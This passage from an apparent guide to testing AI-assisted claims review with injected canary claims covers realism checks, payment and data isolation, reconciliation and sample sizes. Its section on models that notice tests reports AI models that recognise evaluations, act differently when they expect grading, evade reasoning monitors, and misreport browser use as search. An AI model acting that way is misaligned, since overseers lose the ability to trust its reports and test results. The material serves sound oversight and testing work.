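These figures don't mean that screeners recognise a third of the tests at work, because the raters had an hour's introduction to the possible artefacts, were looking for them, and could press a button to see where the threat was. When they rated whether the projected threat looked artificial in general, before turning to specific flaws, the figure was only 14%. But the ratings could also be too low, since screeners can't report a cue that they respond to without noticing, and few have ever seen a real bomb on an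 X-ray. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect flawed images to be easier to spot than real threats. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the projected threats, which probably overstates how well they would do against an actual attacker.

The contrast between bags and trays very likely applies to claims too. A doctored bill stands out in a claim of three sentences and one photograph, and much less so in a thick file of estimates, letters and phone notes. But testers who used only thick files would learn nothing about thin ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues have a similar worry, and want some threats to stay in trays so that screeners keep looking there. They also describe a system that combines the threat and the bag in advance, so that somebody can inspect the results and discard the bad ones. This works only where the screener can't see the actual bag. Insurance reviewers never see the burst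 pipe itself, so the insurer can inspect every canary before using it.

Weeding out odd-looking canaries may also make the test harder. Among the bag images, those with harder-to-recognise threats also tended to look more realistic. If the same is true of claims, using more realistic canaries will lower the catch rate even if the reviewers are as good as before. Testers should therefore be wary of comparing this year's catch rate with last year's if they have improved the canaries in between.

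### Building and checking a batch

The insurer's testers should start by reading a few hundred recent claims of the kind they want to imitate, to learn how long customers take to report a loss, what they attach, which boxes they leave blank and how they write when they are upset. Real files contain mistakes. The Houston division found that it had to imitate the common errors in police submissions, and a claim with every field filled in correctly could look as suspicious as neat handwriting.

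The testers then write several templates and vary the cause of the loss, the amount, the customer's manner and the document that reveals the fault. If every faulty canary concerns a burst pipe, a lapsed policy and $3,200, reviewers will recognise the story by the third one. Having more than one author also helps, because descriptions from a single tester or language model are likely to share a style. Sound canaries should come from the same templates as faulty ones, so that reviewers can't tell the answer by recognising the template.

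A canary's timing, metadata and attachments can also give it away. Ten claims uploaded at nine on a Monday morning would be the insurer's equivalent of consecutive case numbers, and an audit log that lists the quality team as the claim's creator would be its equivalent of the Houston chain of custody. Other giveaways might be a customer record no older than the claim, a PDF whose properties list a tester as the author, or a photograph without the metadata a phone normally adds. Reviewers sometimes phone customers and repair firms, so somebody has to be ready to answer as the customer.

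An expert who didn't write the file should decide the claim without seeing the intended answer. The unexpected results in Houston came from how staff prepared the tests. They accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs when the answer key listed only cocaine. Another sample, a cigarette dipped in PCP, contained too little of the drug to detect on its second submission. The expert should review the final version of the file because disguising a canary can change its right answer. For example, if a tester moves the date of a water leak back three weeks to avoid a suspicious cluster, the leak may fall in the period when the policy was still in force.

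Finally, the testers check whether anyone can pick out the canaries. They can show pairs of claims, one real and one canary, to experienced staff who won't be tested, and ask which is the fake and why. The reasons may be more useful than the score. Guessing would be right half the time on average, and with 40 pairs it would usually produce between 14 and 26 correct answers, so 30 would be a clear warning. A score of 20 is encouraging but doesn't prove that nobody can tell, because staff who can spot the fake around 65% of the time could still score that low.

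A classifier, a program trained to sort claims into real and fake, can find patterns that people overlook, such as upload times or file sizes. The testers should train it on some claims and test it on others, without including the canary flag in its input. They should also compare sound canaries with sound real claims. Faulty canaries differ from ordinary claims partly because they are faulty, so a classifier could pick them out by their lapsed policies even if they otherwise looked real. With only 50 canaries to train on, the classifier may miss patterns that it would find in a larger set.

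Reviewers will discover some canaries anyway, so they need an easy way to report a suspicion. The testers should calculate the catch rate both with and without those canaries. The most observant reviewers may notice both fakes and faults, so dropping their cases could make the group look worse than it is.

### Models that notice tests

In many workflows, both the monitor and the AI that makes the recommendation are language models. If a model recognizes that someone is testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness, that spoils the test just as it would if a person noticed.

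OpenAI researchers study a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model looks beyond the scenario in the prompt and reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor its output. A model can do this without concluding that it is in a test, and it may be wrong about who is watching. In one example, a model had instructions not to use code for intermediate calculations. It considered whether anyone would know if it did, concluded that they would see the code run, and decided to obey. A claims monitor that reasoned this way might check a policy's dates only when it expected someone to grade the answer.

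In March 2026 the researchers reported how this habit developed in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during a stretch of training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. On tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of runs in which o3 explicitly mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI hadn't trained it on alignment tests. On tests of ability the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds. The alignment tests put the model in contrived situations, such as a survey about its own future powers with a safety board asking for a copy. An insurance claim with a lapsed policy is much more ordinary and probably offers fewer hints that it is a test.

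Metagaming appears to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from its staff's use of Codex, a coding agent. But these figures count only what the models wrote in their reasoning. In one test that tempts a model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of that training stretch and release. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. So even if the monitor's reasoning doesn't mention a test, the insurer can't conclude that the monitor believed a canary was a real claim.

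Newer models are more likely to notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents in a newsletter, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so, and expects future Astra models always to be aware unless OpenAI changes course. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

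None of this evidence comes from claims monitors, and a monitor may run on a smaller or older model. The insurer can check its own monitor's model by giving a separate copy a mix of canaries and real claims and asking which are tests. It shouldn't ask the live monitor, because the question would hint that some claims are tests. The check shows whether the canaries contain clues that testers can then remove, but a model that can spot canaries when asked won't necessarily do so unprompted.

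### Replaying real conversations

The surest way to make a test look real is to build it from a real case. OpenAI does this in Deployment Simulation, the replay method it published in June 2026 for predicting how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and the new model writes a reply in place of the old model's. Another language model grades each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers grade real traffic in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

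The replayed conversations passed as real. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations, against 5.4% of the real ones and almost 100% of traditional test sets, which consist mainly of synthetic examples. Since the model sometimes mistakes real users for testers, the insurer can't expect its monitor never to suspect a canary. It should check whether the monitor suspects canaries more often than real claims.

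Replay is harder when the AI uses tools, because something has to supply the tools' responses. OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding sessions from its own staff, using a second language model to simulate the tools. Another model, the discriminator, tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of comparisons. OpenAI then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to live sources. The rate rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

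Passing as real did not guarantee an accurate forecast. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, but the one for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the replay environment and the live one. A canary could have the same weakness if, for example, the claim looked entirely real but its policy record sat in a test database that returned different results from the live one.

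The age and type of the source material matter too. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations that were two to three years old. Its forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. This suggests that an insurer should model its canaries on its own recent claims before turning to old or generic ones. The paper's main experiments also left out business customers, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. A claims workflow would probably involve all three, so an insurer can borrow the method but shouldn't assume the same accuracy.

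Replay also cannot replace canaries for testing a live review gate, because no reviewer sees the new recommendations. If the insurer replayed last month's claims through a new model, it could learn how often the model recommends paying on a lapsed policy, but not how many of those recommendations its reviewers would stop. To find that out, the testers would have to turn the replay into a canary test by hiding the original decisions, establishing the right answers and placing the replayed claims in the live queue.

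Replay can supply the material for a canary. When the new model makes a mistake on a replayed claim, the testers can ask an expert to confirm it, then inject a copy of the claim, with the model's own wrong recommendation, at the review gate. This gives reviewers a mistake that the AI really makes, which even a careful tester may struggle to invent. These canaries will still lean towards mistakes that the grader and the expert could recognise, and the ones they missed may also be the hardest for reviewers to catch.

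## Flagging canaries and keeping them away from real people and reports

If a canary looks enough like a real claim to fool a reviewer, the payment system will also process it as real and send out money. The systems that pay claims, write to customers or report results therefore have to recognise canaries, but the model and the reviewer under test must not be able to. Since the same claim passes through all of them, the insurer has to decide where to keep the canary flag and which people and systems can read it.

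### Carrying the flag or looking it up

The insurer can attach the flag to the claim, so every system that receives the claim also receives the flag. Or it can leave the claim unmarked and store the claim number in the canary registry, which the payment system checks before sending money.

A flag carried on the claim is quick to read and still works when the registry is down. But it goes wherever the claim goes, including the reviewer's screen and the text the insurer's software assembles for the model, unless somebody filters it out at each point. It can also disappear when a system keeps only the fields it recognises. A registry lookup leaves nothing on the claim for the reviewer to notice, but it works only if the registry is available and up to date and the claim keeps its number. If a clerk re-enters the claim under a new number, the payment system will look up that number and find no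 match.

Software testers sometimes combine the two. In a design described by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software projects, each test has an identifier that travels with its messages, and services check a central directory to see which of them should process a message. Services may keep a copy of the directory's answers to save time, but CNCF warns that they must then pick up changes quickly. At the insurer, an out-of-date copy could cause the payment system to pay a canary registered only a minute earlier. Testers should register a canary and confirm that the payment system recognises it before injecting it.

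The insurer could combine them too. The payment system would withhold the money if the flag and the registry both identified the claim as a canary, and pay if neither did. If they disagreed, it would hold the payment and alert someone with access to the registry. Suppose the flag goes missing on one canary in 100 and the lookup wrongly fails for one in 1,000. If these faults are independent, both will affect the same canary one time in 100,000:

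$$0.01 \times 0.001 = 0.00001$$

The barriers won't always be independent. If a clerk re-enters a canary claim under a new number, the claim bypasses the lookup and probably loses its flag too. So the insurer needs at least one barrier that depends on neither, such as making one of its own bank accounts the payee.

### How the flag travels

The ride-hailing company Uber runs tests on the same services that handle its customers' trips, and it has published its design for keeping the tests separate from real trips. Uber calls its flag "tenancy". Each request gets a label when it enters Uber's network, such as `product-foo/testing/TID1234`, and every service that handles the request must include the label in any further requests it makes. When services communicate through a queue, which holds messages until another program processes them, the label goes in the message's header. Databases, temporary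 stores, logs and performance measurements need the label too.

Uber (2024) describes keeping test data either in a logically separate store or in the production database with an extra column that records its tenancy. In the shared database, any query that covers a range of records has to specify the tenancy so that it returns only real trips or only test ones. Uber considers separate stores better for isolation, but a shared database often takes less work to run.

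The extra column suits claims better than a separate store. A separate store would keep canaries out of the insurer's reports almost automatically, but reviewers draw their work from the main claims database, so they would never see the canaries unless the insurer merged the two sources in the queue. With the extra column, an analyst who forgets the filter will count the canaries, but the insurer can reduce that risk by giving analysts a version of the table that leaves them out. Uber similarly recommends putting the isolation logic at a central point through which all the data flows, so that individual services don't have to deal with it. The insurer must also keep the column off the reviewer's screen and out of the model's prompt, which is easy to overlook if its software passes the whole record to the model.

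Uber's design lets services treat test traffic differently, so a service that verifies users' phone numbers might skip the check for test users. That does little harm when the aim is to find out whether new code works. But if the insurer's monitor skipped its checks on canaries, the test would be worthless, so only the systems that carry out decisions or report on them should read the flag.

The flag also has to outlast the request that brought it in. CNCF points out that batch jobs and scheduled tasks don't start from an outside request, so they have no label to inherit. One such job is the insurer's nightly payment run, which collects every approved claim from the database. A flag that existed only in the original web request will be gone by then, so the insurer has to store the flag with the claim or rely on the registry.

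OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does as it runs, can do part of this work. Its *Baggage* page describes a set of labels that services pass to one another, mostly without extra programming. However, the labels go out with most network requests, and the OpenTelemetry project warns that they can reach outside companies. If the insurer rents its AI model from another company, that company could receive the canary flag. The model would normally read only the prompt, but an AI agent with access to logs or network traffic might find the label there. A random identifier that means nothing without the registry is safer than the word "test", as long as real claims also carry random identifiers.

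OpenTelemetry also has an attribute for synthetic traffic, `user_agent.synthetic.type`, with the standard values "bot" and "test". OpenTelemetry's *User agent* listed the attribute's status as "Development" in April 2026, and OpenTelemetry used the same wording in July, so the definition could still change. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for HTTP metrics*, the attribute is opt-in for web traffic metrics, so a standard dashboard won't separate test traffic until somebody turns the attribute on.

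Even then, the attribute only describes traffic and doesn't stop a payment. Software may infer its value from the name that the sending program gives, and each component applies its own definition of a test. A tester who files a canary through an ordinary web browser would look like any other customer. The insurer could use the attribute to filter its server charts, but it would still need its own flag for claims.

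### Containing one claim

To contain the water-damage claim under the lapsed policy, with its made-up recommendation to pay $3,200, the testers start with the customer's identity. They choose a name and date of birth that match no customer on file, an address where the insurer collects the post, a phone number and email address that reach the testing team, and a bank account that the insurer owns. Any letter or payment sent by mistake then goes to the insurer. A website that generates fake identities may produce the name of a living person, and a street address taken from a map may be somebody's home. The details should vary from canary to canary, because a shared postcode would identify them as tests just as other visible metadata would.

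A canary could also leave a false record in an outside database, or attach a suspicion to a real person who has the same name as the invented customer. This can happen because the insurer's software may send the name on a claim to a fraud database shared by many insurers, a credit agency or a government register. The insurer should therefore send all outgoing queries through one gateway, which recognises canaries and returns answers the testers have prepared for them. Those answers have to look normal, because reviewers will soon notice if the fraud check comes back blank only on canaries.

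The Houston forensic laboratory avoided outside databases partly by limiting its mock cases to property and other nonviolent crimes. Hundl and colleagues explain that examiners normally search only the local database for these crimes, so they can follow their usual procedure without being told that anything is different. A wider search could link a mock crime to a member of staff, because staff volunteers supply the fingerprints and have aliases only in the local database. Their prints are also in the state and federal databases, where the laboratory registers all its employees.

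For DNA, Houston's analysts must compare every unknown profile with an internal database of staff profiles and purchased samples, which keeps the mock profiles out of CODIS, the US national DNA database. Both restrictions limit what the tests cover. The fingerprint cases don't test how examiners handle violent crimes, and Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that the DNA cases cover only analysis and interpretation. An insurer could similarly keep its canaries below the amount at which it consults the shared fraud database, but it would then learn nothing about larger claims.

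If the monitor raises an alert and the reviewer misses the lapse date, the claims system creates a payment instruction as it would for a real claim. The insurer should block the payment at the last point before the money leaves, where the payment system hands the instruction to the bank. Uber suggests connecting test traffic to a stand-in for the bank, or to the bank's test system if it has one. An earlier block would involve fewer systems, but it would hide any fault between the reviewer's decision and the payment, such as an old approved copy that replaces a rejected claim. Without any block, the insurer would pay out real money, as happened with the subsidies paid for GAO's fictitious applicants.

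The stand-in should record the amount, payee and time, then reply as the bank would. Without a confirmation, the claims system might retry the payment or pass the claim to the staff who handle failed payments, and they would find that the customer doesn't exist.

Letters, emails and text messages need the same kind of block, just before the insurer would send them to a printer or mail server. Approving a water-damage claim might also trigger actions that are easier to forget, such as booking a plumber, raising the customer's premium, setting money aside in the accounts and notifying a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). Before injecting the first canary, the testers should follow several real claims to the end and list every system that receives something.

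### Facebook's isolated bots

Facebook faced a larger version of this problem when it built WW, a simulation in which bots acted as users of its social network. *WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes how some bots played scammers and others their targets, so that engineers could look for ways to hinder the scammers. The bots ran on the company's real infrastructure, which consisted of hundreds of millions of lines of code.

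Facebook gave the bots test accounts and used the platform's privacy rules and a restricted set of permitted actions to keep them away from real users. It used configuration controls to separate the bots' activity from the data it logged about real users, so that the simulation would not distort its production metrics. It also had to reduce the risk that the bots would crash the live system or use up its computing capacity. The insurer also needs to protect real users, production metrics and the live system, although a few dozen canaries a week are unlikely to overload its servers.

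Ahlgren and colleagues distinguished between bots that could only read and bots that could also act. A read-only bot could potentially use real data because it couldn't change anything. Bots that acted needed stronger isolation, and part of Facebook's strategy was to generate large artificial networks of users for them. Reading can also change data, as when opening a message marks it as read, so WW's designers treated fetching a message as an action and looking at it as a separate observation. At the insurer, a reviewer who opens a real customer's file because of a canary might lock the file or trigger a notice to the customer. Testers who build a canary from a copy of a closed claim should therefore remove the copy's links to the original policy.

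The paper describes the design of an early system and gives no figures on how well the isolation worked. WW's bots also interacted with one another, and no employee had to mistake them for real users. A canary has to reach a real reviewer, so the insurer cannot isolate it as completely.

### Reports, training data and memory

Even a few canaries can distort statistics about rare faults. Five for each of the insurer's ten reviewers would add 50 claims to the 1,000 real ones under review each week. If half of the canaries were faulty, they would add 25 faulty recommendations to the real ten. A report that included them would show the share of faulty recommendations rising from 1% to 3.3%:

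$$\frac{10 + 25}{1{,}000 + 50} \approx 0.033$$

Managers might conclude that the AI had suddenly become much worse. Similarly, Uber says it labels its logs and metrics because unlabelled test traffic can cause false alerts and skew training data.

Some dashboards should still include canaries. Reviewers spend time on them, so a workload report that left them out would show 100 claims per reviewer instead of 105. The counter on a reviewer's own screen must include them too. If it showed 100 after the reviewer had finished 105, the reviewer could tell how many canaries had been in the queue.

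Regulatory returns, the figures an insurer must submit to its regulator, need a stricter check because a mistake is harder to correct and may count as misreporting. Before submitting a return, staff can check that its claim count equals the number of claims in the database minus the canaries listed in the registry. If the database holds 10,050 claims for the period and 50 of them are canaries, the return should show 10,000. Money set aside in the accounts for canaries needs a similar check at the end of each quarter, when some canaries may still be open.

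Canaries can also cause harm by entering training data, since many organisations could use their reviewers' past decisions to train the next version of a model. A faulty canary that a reviewer approved would then become an example of a correct payment on a lapsed policy. A model trained on canaries that reviewers caught might learn to recognise the testers' work, which could make later tests less informative. The insurer should exclude both kinds and check the registry each time somebody builds a dataset, because an older copy of the claims may lack the flag.

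Some AI agents keep notes from one case and use them in later ones. After processing a canary with an inflated repair bill, an agent might note that the repair firm overcharges. If the testers copied the firm's name from a real claim, the note could count against honest customers for months. Telling the agent not to take notes on that claim would reveal the test. Instead, the system that stores the notes can label each one with its claim number so that testers can delete the canary notes later. Summaries are harder to clean because they may combine notes from many claims. The insurer should delete canary notes before the agent writes a summary, or have the agent write a new summary after they are deleted. Using an invented repair firm also avoids making human reviewers suspicious of a real one.

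The table shows which parts of the insurer's workflow can recognise a canary and how each should handle it.

| Component | What it receives | Can it recognise a canary? | What it does with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model or agent | The claim, if the canary enters before the AI | No | Makes a recommendation as usual |
| Monitor | The claim and the recommendation | No | Checks it as usual |
| Reviewer's screen | The claim, the recommendation and any alert | No | Shows it like any other claim |
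| Reviewer's workload counter | The number of finished claims | No | Counts it |
| Gateway for outside queries | The customer's details | Yes | Returns a prepared answer and sends nothing out |
| Last step before the bank | The payment instruction | Yes | Withholds the money, records the attempt and returns a confirmation |
| Last step before the printer or mail server | The finished message | Yes | Stores the message without sending it |
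| Management reports and regulatory returns | Claim records | Yes | Leave it out |
| Software that builds training data | Claims and past decisions | Yes | Leaves it out |
| Store for the agent's notes | Notes with claim numbers | Yes | Keeps its notes separable until testers delete them |

### Test data that escaped

On the evening of July 3, 2017, financial websites and trading screens showed the shares of several large companies at exactly $123.47. *Nasdaq glitch sees one stock rise 3,000%* (Martin, 2017) reports that Amazon appeared to have fallen 87% and the games company Zynga appeared to have risen more than 3,000%. The prices came from a daily test of Nasdaq's data feed. Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017) reports that several data providers, including Google and Bloomberg itself, had shown the test data as real prices. Nobody traded at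 those prices, and Nasdaq said its systems had no technical fault.

UTP Plan's *UTP SIP Transmission Schedule*, the timetable for the shared feed of Nasdaq share prices, warns that outside market hours the feed may carry "unmarked test data" on the same channels as real prices. Customers have to protect their own databases, and in effect the time of day takes the place of a flag.

That flag was unusually easy to misread on July 3. Under the timetable, the feed carries real data until 8 p.m. on a normal day but only until 5 p.m. when the market closes early, as it did that day before a public holiday. *Market Data Glitch Shows Tech Companies' Stock Prices Crashing* (Corvo, 2017) reports that the false prices appeared at around 6:30 p.m. Software that used the normal timetable would have treated them as late trading. This is an inference from the timetable, but it would explain why a daily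 test caused trouble on that particular evening.

Cleanup depended on the companies that had received the data. Bindi's *Amazon, Apple, Google stock prices go haywire* reports that Nasdaq told them to treat every message after 5:16 p.m. as test data and delete it. In November 2017 the feed's operators introduced separate channels for evening tests. The old arrangement would be even less reliable now. UTP Plan's *SIP Extended Trading Hours Implementation* (2026) sets December 6, 2026, as the date for extending the trading session to about 23 hours a day, subject to regulatory approval and the exchanges' readiness. The session would start at 9 p.m., so the current weeknight test slot, 9:30 to 10:30 p.m., would fall inside it.

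Corvo adds that exchanges often use test symbols, which are codes reserved for testing. They work like the insurer's reserved identities. If the false prices had appeared only under test symbols, the websites might have shown an unfamiliar company at $123.47, but not a collapse in Amazon's shares.

A tsunami test in the United States went wrong in 2018, apparently because two parts of the test message conflicted. At about 8:30 a.m. on February 6, the National Tsunami Warning Center sent a routine test, and the AccuWeather app then sent a false alert to phones along the East Coast, the Gulf of Mexico and the Caribbean. Claims Journal's *AccuWeather Blames NWS for Bogus East Coast Tsunami Warning* (2018) reports that the header contained the word "TEST", but AccuWeather's computers relied on codes elsewhere in the message. The National Weather Service took about half an hour to correct the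 alert, according to The Texas Tribune's *National Weather Service, AccuWeather trade blame for false tsunami warning* (2018).

NPR (2018) reported that the Weather Service denied responsibility and said at least one private company had misinterpreted its test. AccuWeather first said that the codes marked the message as a real warning. That evening, AccuWeather (2018) said the codes conflicted, indicating either a real warning or a test. Each side had an interest in blaming the other. AccuWeather later listed similar leaks from October 2014 and April 2018. The insurer can avoid this kind of conflict by defining one machine-readable flag and making every system that acts on claims use it.

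AccuWeather had reason to take a doubtful message seriously, because a tsunami may arrive within minutes of a warning. An app that discarded every message containing the word "test" could suppress a real alert. A workflow that handles urgent medical cases should also treat doubtful cases as real. The insurer, by contrast, can usually hold a doubtful payment for an hour with little harm to the customer.

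### Lost flags and false flags

When a canary loses its flag, the insurer may treat an invented customer as a real one. Reserved details protect against this if the payment system also keeps a short list of the testers' bank accounts and blocks payments to them, whether or not the canary is flagged. Testers can check this in a copy of the system by removing a canary's flag and registry entry and seeing whether the payment is still blocked.

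The opposite failure harms a real customer. Suppose a software fault flags a genuine $3,200 claim as a canary. The reviewer approves the claim, but the payment system withholds the money and records it as paid. The customer gets no letter, and the insurer's statistics omit the claim. Every containment measure has worked as designed, so if the customer phones to complain, the person who answers will see a completed payment.

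The main safeguard is that no system should withhold money until the registry confirms the flag. Only the testers' injection tool should be able to create a flagged claim, and nobody should be able to add a flag to an existing one. A customer message about a flagged claim should alert the testing team, unless it came from one of the reserved addresses. The flag should have a time limit, after which the claim should go to a person with access to the registry, because just removing the flag would let a forgotten canary be processed as a real claim.

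People outside the insurer must not be able to forge the flag. A fraudster who marked a claim as a test could avoid a check or keep an attempted fraud out of the records, even if the claim went unpaid. OpenTelemetry's baggage has no built-in way to verify where a label came from. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* advises organisations not to accept such labels from clients outside their trusted systems, and suggests removing them where traffic enters the network. For labels set inside the network, CNCF suggests signed tokens, which let a service check that an authorised system issued them. Uber gives its test traffic verified identities.

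The insurer should discard any flag that arrives from outside, verify its own flags, and never relax a check on identity, fraud or access because of a flag. A forged flag would then be of little use for getting a claim through.

### Reconciliation and deletion

The testers need to account for every canary they inject. Suppose they injected 50 last week, the payment system withheld 30 payments, and reviewers refused 18 claims. The two missing canaries may still be waiting in a queue, or a clerk may have re-entered them under new numbers. The testers should stop injecting until they find both, and should search by name, phone number and bank account as well as by claim number. They should also search the records of outgoing letters and outside queries for the reserved identities, since a canary can leak before the payment system or a reviewer stops it.

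They also need to check in the other direction, by confirming that every flagged claim and every withheld payment has an entry in the registry. They should compare individual claim numbers, not just totals. If one canary has lost its flag and one real claim has gained one, the total will still be 50 and won't reveal the customer whose money the insurer is holding. The check should run daily, because a weekly one could leave that customer waiting several extra days.

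Once a canary has finished its path and the testers have recorded the result, they can delete it. They should begin with the queues and the live claims database, then clear search indexes, temporary copies and the agent's notes. Each copy should keep its flag until it is deleted, and the registry should keep the claim number permanently. Otherwise, if the insurer restored an old backup, the nightly payment run might include an approved claim with no sign that it was a test.

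The registry should also keep the right answer, the actual result and the date. Houston's Quality Division keeps a similar record of each mock case, including the expected and reported results and the analyst who did the work. The law may require the insurer to keep some of its logs. Anyone who later builds a report or a training set from those logs will need the list of claim numbers to remove the canaries.

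## Setting the injection rate and the cap

Every canary takes up a reviewer's time and makes a real customer wait a little longer. But if the insurer injects too few, it can't tell whether its reviewers catch half of the faults or nearly all of them. The testers should work out how many canaries they need to answer their question, then check whether the workflow can absorb that many. The examples below assume 20 faulty canaries a week, injected at the review gate and spread over the ten reviewers, so each sees about two.

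### Estimating a catch rate

Medical researchers who want to know how common a condition is have to decide how many people to examine. The usual formula, given in *Sample size calculation for prevalence studies using Scalex and ScalaR calculators*, works equally well for canaries:

$$n = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of faulty canaries, *p* is the catch rate the testers expect, *d* is the margin of error they will accept, and *z* is 1.96 for the customary 95% confidence. To estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, they need:

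$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.05^2} \approx 246$$

At 20 a week, that takes about 12 weeks. A smaller margin needs many more canaries because the formula divides by the margin squared. An estimate to within ten points needs 62 canaries, or about three weeks, while one to within two points needs 1,537, or about a year and a half. Testers who don't know the catch rate can enter 50%, which gives the largest sample, 385 for a five-point margin. The formula also applies to sound canaries. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within five points takes 139 of them.

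The formula doesn't include the number of real claims, so an insurer that reviews 1,000 claims a week needs the same 246 canaries as one that reviews 100,000. That number is harder to reach in a small workflow. Houston's target of 5% of casework produced one mock firearms case a month, and at that pace 246 cases would take more than 20 years.

The calculation also assumes the catch rate stays the same. If the insurer updates its AI every four weeks, the testers get only 80 faulty canaries per version, and their margin of error is about nine percentage points.

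### Scores for individual reviewers

A reviewer who sees two faulty canaries a week would need 123 weeks, more than two years, to see 246. After ten weeks, each reviewer has seen 20. If all ten reviewers were equally good, with a true catch rate of 80%, the luckiest would typically have caught about 19 and the unluckiest about 13, so a ranking would reflect only chance.

Airport screening data show how many test images it takes to measure real differences between people. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 test images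 per screener. For scores that have consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 images, and ideally more than 0.9, which took 481. The screeners saw about 13 test images a week. At two canaries a week, the insurer's reviewers would need 14 months to see 125, about two years to see 214, and more than four and a half years to see 481.

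These figures come from a visual search task, and they depend on how much the people tested differ. As the average hit rate at the airport rose over the four years and most scores neared the maximum, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 roughly doubled, from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found the same problem with cabin bags, where nearly everyone scored so high that even seven months of data were too unreliable to judge individuals. In hold baggage, with harder images prepared in advance, screeners' scores on odd and even days correlated at 0.70 after only one month. An insurer that wants to compare reviewers should therefore avoid canaries that almost everybody catches.

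Exam boards in England do act on individual results. They hide answers that senior examiners have already marked, called seeds, among the answers an examiner marks on screen. *Description of the Marking Process Used in External Exams in General Qualifications* (2014), by the exams regulator Ofqual, reports that three boards automatically suspended an examiner who failed too many seeds, until a team leader restored access. The other boards treated failures as a reason to investigate. At every board, people decided whether to stop an examiner permanently. Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) reports that some systems stop an examiner from marking one question but let them continue with the rest.

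If the evidence is wrong, a pause that a team leader can lift the same day does less damage than a bad rating. Two canaries a week give the insurer enough evidence to discuss a missed claim with the reviewer, but not enough to include a catch rate in anyone's annual appraisal.

### A weekly alarm

An insurer may not need a precise catch rate to notice that something has gone badly wrong. Suppose its reviewers normally catch 90% of faulty canaries, and it wants to know promptly if that falls to 70%. With 20 faulty canaries a week, it would expect two misses in a normal week and six after the fall. The testers need a threshold somewhere in between. If *m* is the share of canaries that reviewers miss, the chance of five or more misses is:

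$$P(\text{5 or more}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}m^k(1-m)^{20-k}$$

The table gives the chance of an alert in any one week for three possible thresholds.

| Alert when reviewers miss | True catch rate 90% (false alert) | True catch rate 80% | True catch rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 13.3% | 59% | 89% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 37% | 76% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 20% | 58% |

Five is a reasonable choice. It produces a false alert about twice a year and detects a fall to 70% in the first week about three times out of four. It is much less sensitive to a fall to 80%, which would double the number of faults that get through.

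Fewer canaries make every threshold worse. With five a week, alerting at two misses would raise a false alert in 8% of normal weeks and detect the fall to 70% only 47% of the time. Adding more alarms also produces more false alerts. An insurer that applied the five-miss rule separately to ten teams, each with 20 canaries, would get at least one false alert in about 36% of normal weeks.

### Running totals

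The weekly rule starts from zero every Monday, so four misses one week and four the next never trigger it. Sequential methods avoid this by updating a running score after each canary. One of the most common is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which hospitals use to monitor surgeons and other care. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* defines the score after case *t* as:

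$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t)$$

The weight *W* depends on the result, the normal failure rate *c*₀, and the lowest unacceptable failure rate *c*ₐ. A success has weight ln((1 − *c*ₐ)/(1 − *c*₀)) and a failure has weight ln(*c*ₐ/*c*₀). For the insurer, *c*₀ is 10% and *c*ₐ is 30%, so a success lowers the score by 0.25 and a failure raises it by 1.10. The score never falls below zero, which prevents a long run of successes from hiding a later decline.

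Multiplying both weights by four and rounding makes the method easy to follow on paper. Each miss adds four, each catch subtracts one, and the insurer investigates when the score reaches 13. If the next six canaries are a miss, a catch, two misses, a catch and a miss, the score goes 4, 3, 7, 11, 10, 14, and the alert comes at the sixth canary.

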